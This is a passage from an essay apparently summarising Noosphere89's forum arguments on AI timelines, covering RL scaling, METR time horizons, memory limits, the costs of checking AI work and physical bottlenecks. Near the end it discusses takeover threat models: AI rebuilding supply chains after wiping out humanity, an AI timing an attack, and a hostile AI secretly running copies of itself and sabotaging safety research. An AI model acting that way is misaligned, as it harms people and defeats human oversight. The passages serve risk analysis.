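Sharmake and Ord agreed more about reinforcement learning (RL). Ord had argued that much of its benefit comes from getting models to use more inference compute. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1, and this improved performance about as much as having o1 write three times as many tokens. Sharmake accepted most of this and called the expansion of RL in 2025–2027 a one-time boost. The reasoning is presumably that RL began as a small part of training, so companies could expand it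 quickly until it rivalled pre-training, but after that it can grow only as fast as total compute.

Sharmake also suspected that RL mainly brings out abilities the pre-trained model already has. In one experiment Nesov describes, models with RL training did better than their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem. But the base models overtook them between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the type of problem. The training runs were short, at most 450 steps, so this is weak evidence about what RL can do with far more compute. Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

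Ord replied that companies were increasing pre-training compute less than threefold a year, compared with more than tenfold before, and that each tenfold increase brought less practical benefit, perhaps because the models had already been trained on all the books. He did not challenge the scaling law itself. Almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute. xAI had scaled up the most, yet its model was only about the fifth best. Ord estimated that pre-training's contribution to progress had roughly halved, at least for a while.

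Much of this disagreement arises because Ord looked at the models that companies sell, while Nesov looked at the largest systems they can train on. A company may keep its models small because large ones cost too much to run. Ord counted that as part of the stall, but this limit could end when cheaper chips arrive. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* supports Sharmake here. GPT-5 was smaller than the compute of 2024 allowed, and GPT-4.5 was large but lacked the full benefit of RL, so neither was a fair test of scale. New systems installed in 2026 would make it possible to serve bigger models with the full benefit of RL. Still, Ord was right that pre-training no longer determined which company had the best model.

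### From hours to months

Around the beginning of 2026, Sharmake estimated that, if time horizons doubled every seven months, pre-training alone would probably be enough to reach one to three months before the data ran out in the early 2030s. METR, which measures time horizons, counts a month as 167 working hours. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025, so reaching one month from there takes 7.4 doublings and reaching three months takes nine.

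| Starting point | Doubling time | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| 6 hours, December 2025 | 7 months | autumn 2028 | autumn 2029 |
| 6 hours, December 2025 | 3.5 months | spring 2027 | autumn 2027 |

So the estimate holds if METR's figures keep doubling every seven months. By December 2025, they had risen about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months, which makes Sharmake's dates look late. But the figures could have been off by a factor of two or more in either direction, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models.

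The words "pre-training alone" are harder to justify. METR tests finished models, which have also had RL and other improvements, so its trend can't show what pre-training would have achieved without them. The figures also come mostly from software tasks, and time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Sharmake thought the main difficulty was getting from tasks that take months to tasks that would take a century. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, going from one month to a hundred years takes about six years. If compute growth fell from 3.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year and growth in task length slowed in proportion, each doubling would take about twenty months and the same increase about seventeen years. Better algorithms or working long-term memory could shorten this, but the potential delay shows why Noosphere89 cares so much about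 what AI can do before the slowdown.

### The view from late 2026

Capabilities have not slowed down yet. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026".

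Noosphere89 is "pretty certain" that this index and METR's time horizons measure the same thing in different units, so that steady gains on the index correspond to steady doublings of the horizon. That is true if every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount, but nobody has tested this on tasks lasting months.

Forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) reported that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sharmake's mild disagreement with AGI by 2028 is still defensible at the lower end of that range, but placing most of the probability for automated AI research in the 2030s now looks too late.

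Nesov had named the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic as an early sign of whether scaling would continue. According to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026), Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times that of a year earlier. The company also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments make the $140 billion system of 2028 much more plausible, but they cover serving customers as well as training, so they don't amount to a single $770 billion training system.

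Physical construction is less certain. Nesov calculated that continuing the 2022–2026 trend would require five-gigawatt training systems in 2028, but saw little sign that companies were building them. Growth in compute could therefore begin to slow after 2026, at the early end of Noosphere89's range.

This evidence doesn't settle the argument with Ord, because the index measures finished models and cannot separate pre-training from RL. Companies still consider pre-training important enough to plan around. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow more time for security and alignment, as Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Sharmake had said that 2026 and 2027 would show whether pre-training still brought worthwhile gains, and the larger models that could show this were only becoming practical to serve in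 2026.

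## What does Noosphere89 think current models lack, and what delays their effect on the world?

Noosphere89's main technical concern about language models is that they stop learning when training ends. Noosphere89 expects this to keep AI from replacing most workers until developers fix it, after which change could come quickly. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Newer models make better use of written notes and hold up better on long tasks, but agents have still failed badly when later sessions depend on earlier ones. Noosphere89 also points to delays outside the models, such as human checking and supply chains.

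### Frozen weights

A model's weights stay the same once developers finish training it, so while people use it, it can learn only from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This is called in-context learning. A model that sees three invoices in a company's format can fill in a fourth, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. A clerk's brain keeps changing, so the clerk still knows the format next week. Noosphere89 thinks this difference explains why models do so much worse than people at some simple tasks.

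They made the case at greatest length in an unsigned comment from mid-2025 or later, which another participant calls "Noosphere's comment". Their example was Claude repeatedly getting stuck in loops while playing Pokémon. They also think insight depends on memory, because people usually get a small result first and build on it over weeks. They think summaries of earlier work help only partly, and they quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose coding assistant often undid an optimisation from earlier in the session because its summary had left out the reason for it.

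Noosphere89's crux is whether in-context learning can replace changing weights within the compute budgets companies will realistically have in 2030. They did not rule this out, and were "fairly sympathetic" to the view that language models can already get to AGI. A second crux is whether context windows will keep growing as they have since 2019. Longer contexts need more memory, and memory chips no longer improve exponentially. They gave about a 52% probability to what seems to be the hypothesis that language models will not become much better at acting on their own.

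### Is memory the only blocker?

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compared a model without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never get better at it, whereas an ordinary worker soon learns to spot common errors, even in data entry. In the comments, Noosphere89 called memory "probably the only blocker" to "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that a company could use much as it uses remote employees. They expected such systems to lead to AGI and superintelligence.

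The same gap is therefore a reason to expect both delay and sudden progress. While it remains, a model may do most parts of a job well and still be unable to replace the person who does it. If developers then add memory to a model that is already good at everything else, it could take over many jobs at about the same time. Noosphere89 saw a possible first step in a 2025 paper on test-time training, in which parts of a model keep changing their weights while it runs. The researchers used it to make a reasonably consistent one-minute Tom and Jerry cartoon. If the method scaled and worked in other kinds of model, Noosphere89 wrote, it would be "the final breakthrough sufficient for AGI". The cartoon is limited evidence for that hope, and Noosphere89 later said they expected early memory systems to work badly.

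In reply, Herd agreed about memory but thought models also lacked skill in managing long trains of thought. People learn a few habits, such as checking that a step is really finished or recalling where they are in a plan, and use them on tasks of any length without having to practise on longer and longer ones. Herd thought that memory and these skills could make time horizons double faster than every seven months, or even "jump to infinity", although the difficulty of the individual steps would still limit them.

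Herd's post also gives a reason to doubt that memory is the only blocker. Developers could already give a model summaries of its work or a searchable database of notes, or fine-tune it, which changes its weights through further training. But in the projects Herd knew of, people decided what the model should remember, because agents were not competent enough to decide for themselves. If that is right, agents need to become more capable before they can make good use of memory.

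Another participant in the later discussion objected that humans gain so much from memory because the rest of the human mind is already there, and that a language model that went on training in the usual way would still need far more examples than a person to learn a new concept. Noosphere89 pointed to BabyLM, a research challenge in which models trained on a small amount of text reached roughly the language ability of OpenAI's GPT-2. They took this as a sign that models use data inefficiently mainly because companies have had no need to economize on it. The BabyLM result is encouraging evidence about grammar, but it doesn't show that a model could learn a profession from a few months of experience.

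### Long tasks and error rates

Noosphere89 also argued that a model has a fixed error rate, while people get better during a task. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. A new model with half the error rate will have twice the time horizon, so horizons can keep growing even though every model fails in the same way. Noosphere89 quoted Gwern's observation that a person who can't solve a problem in four hours may well solve it in 48, and that a step that went wrong at first may soon become routine.

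This advantage may already be gone, at least on the tasks METR uses. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares curves showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds that Claude's slope has "basically" caught up with the slope for METR's human testers. The figure in the title, more than 800,000 years, is presumably the task length at which the two curves would cross. That length is far outside the data, but the similar slopes are still evidence against a fixed error rate.

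METR's results are less informative about work that depends on memory. Noosphere89 cited an argument by lc, another LessWrong user, that METR had unintentionally chosen tasks where long-term memory hardly matters. Herd suspected the same. A programming task with clear instructions may take a person all day and still fit in a context window, but the knowledge needed to run a department probably won't.

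### Memory systems in 2025 and 2026

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers can't simply leave training on because new learning overwrites what the model already knows, a problem researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". Neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said at an event covered by Workday that current models lack "fast weights", connections that change quickly as the brain's do. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that methods for updating weights during use may be closer than people assume, and that AGI could then arrive sooner.

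*Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models also make better use of written memories, and predicts that this will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. Models still differ in how well they do this. Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

*What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?*, a survey of research, describes larger gains. StateLM, a system that takes notes and deletes text it no longer needs, scored 52% on research tasks where standard models scored 5%. Another system, Pichay, cut context use by 93%, which would make the slow improvement of memory chips much less of a problem. But in MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark, agents that were near-perfect at recalling stored information failed badly on tasks spanning several interdependent sessions. This is close to the weakness Noosphere89 described.

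The survey also includes a proof that one class of learning system, if it has a finite number of parameters, cannot keep learning without forgetting something. This need not stop AI from matching people, who also forget things. In April 2025, Noosphere89 called in-context learning "way too weak to matter" as a substitute for changing weights. In-context learning clearly matters when a model has good notes, but the MemoryArena result suggests that notes alone were not yet enough for a long job.

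### Benchmarks and checking costs

On 15 April 2025, Noosphere89 shared an Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain about why AI's benchmark scores had outpaced its economic impact. In Noosphere89's summary, benchmark designers had underestimated how fast AI would improve and had little incentive to test realistic uses. A model could therefore do very well on the tests without being able to do the jobs they seemed to represent.

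The need for people to check AI's work is another reason for delay. Noosphere89 quoted an argument that where mistakes are expensive and hard to find, companies will keep people to do this checking until the AI is almost perfectly reliable, and that demand for those people will then fall abruptly. Noosphere89 therefore expected AI's usefulness to jump suddenly even if the models improved gradually.

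Suppose a company needs 1,000 reports. A person earning $60 an hour takes an hour to write one. An AI draft costs $1, and a person needs 20 minutes to check it. If the check finds a mistake, a person rewrites the report from scratch. Any mistake that nobody catches costs the company $1,000.

| Share of drafts with a mistake | Cost per report with checking | Cost per report without checking | Human hours under the cheaper method |
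|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $51 | $501 | 833 |
| 10% | $27 | $101 | 433 |
| 3% | $22.80 | $31 | 363 |
| 2% | $22.20 | $21 | 0 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, human work falls by only about a sixth. When it falls from 3% to 2%, the company stops checking and all the remaining work disappears. If an uncaught mistake cost $10,000, the company would stop checking at an error rate of about 0.2%. Since the cost of mistakes varies widely between jobs, total employment might fall in many small steps, unless something like working memory made models much more reliable at everything at once.

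The argument is also in tension with Noosphere89's optimism about alignment, which relies on checking being far easier than doing the work. Easier checking means that supervising AI will protect fewer jobs. If a check took two minutes instead of 20, the company in the example would need only 133 hours of human work at a 10% error rate, not 433.

### People as the slow step

Noosphere89 cited Amdahl's law against "cyborgism" because people can be the slow step when they work with AI. Under this law, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work behind a software release, and people do the rest, such as review, testing and planning. If AI made coding three times faster, the release would be only about 1.4 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times faster. Logan Riggs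 Smith, another forum member, agreed that fully independent AI would eventually win, but thought better tools could keep people useful for longer. In a quick take, Noosphere89 went further and suggested that adding a person to an AI company might one day make the company worse.

### Hands, tools and supply chains

Physical limits could also slow a very intelligent AI. When LessWrong users discussed whether orcas might be far more intelligent than people, Noosphere89 replied that even an enormous increase in intelligence would help orcas little, because they live in water, which rules out many technologies, and their bodies are badly suited to using tools. An AI is in a better position because it can pay or persuade people to act for it.

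An unsigned comment on Byrnes's post about takeoff applies a similar argument to superintelligence. It is almost certainly by Noosphere89, since it repeats points from their exchange with Greenblatt about the same post. The commenter ranked logistics as the second most important crux in the takeoff debate, behind how far AI can improve without more compute. Advanced nanotechnology might let an AI make what it needs from local materials, but the commenter expected that to take at least a year of real experiments. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo are a poor guide here, because they could lose any number of games without consequence and always had a clear record of who had won.

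Byrnes thinks AGIs could wipe out humanity and rebuild industry after very little preparation. A reply to the comment described how a single AI with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots could gather more chips, panels and robot parts from the ruins. The commenter first answered that the power grid would fail within days, but then realised that the scenario didn't depend on the grid and accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly". The dispute still matters for AI control because an AI that needs human industry for years has more reason to avoid an early attack, which gives people more time to catch it.

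### When society reacts

Noosphere89 expects governments and the public to react suddenly once many people lose their jobs, and thinks that by then either AI will be aligned well enough or it will be too late to control it. The need to check AI's work makes this more worrying, because if companies keep their human checkers until AI is nearly perfect, mass unemployment will be a very late warning. Noosphere89 doesn't expect many other clear warnings either. They think a hostile AI would probably begin by secretly running copies of itself inside an AI company and sabotaging safety research.

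For the same reason, they thought campaigners had tried to win over the public too early. They endorsed a social media post arguing that the open letter calling for a pause in AI development should have waited until spring 2026, when AI would be strange enough to frighten ordinary people.
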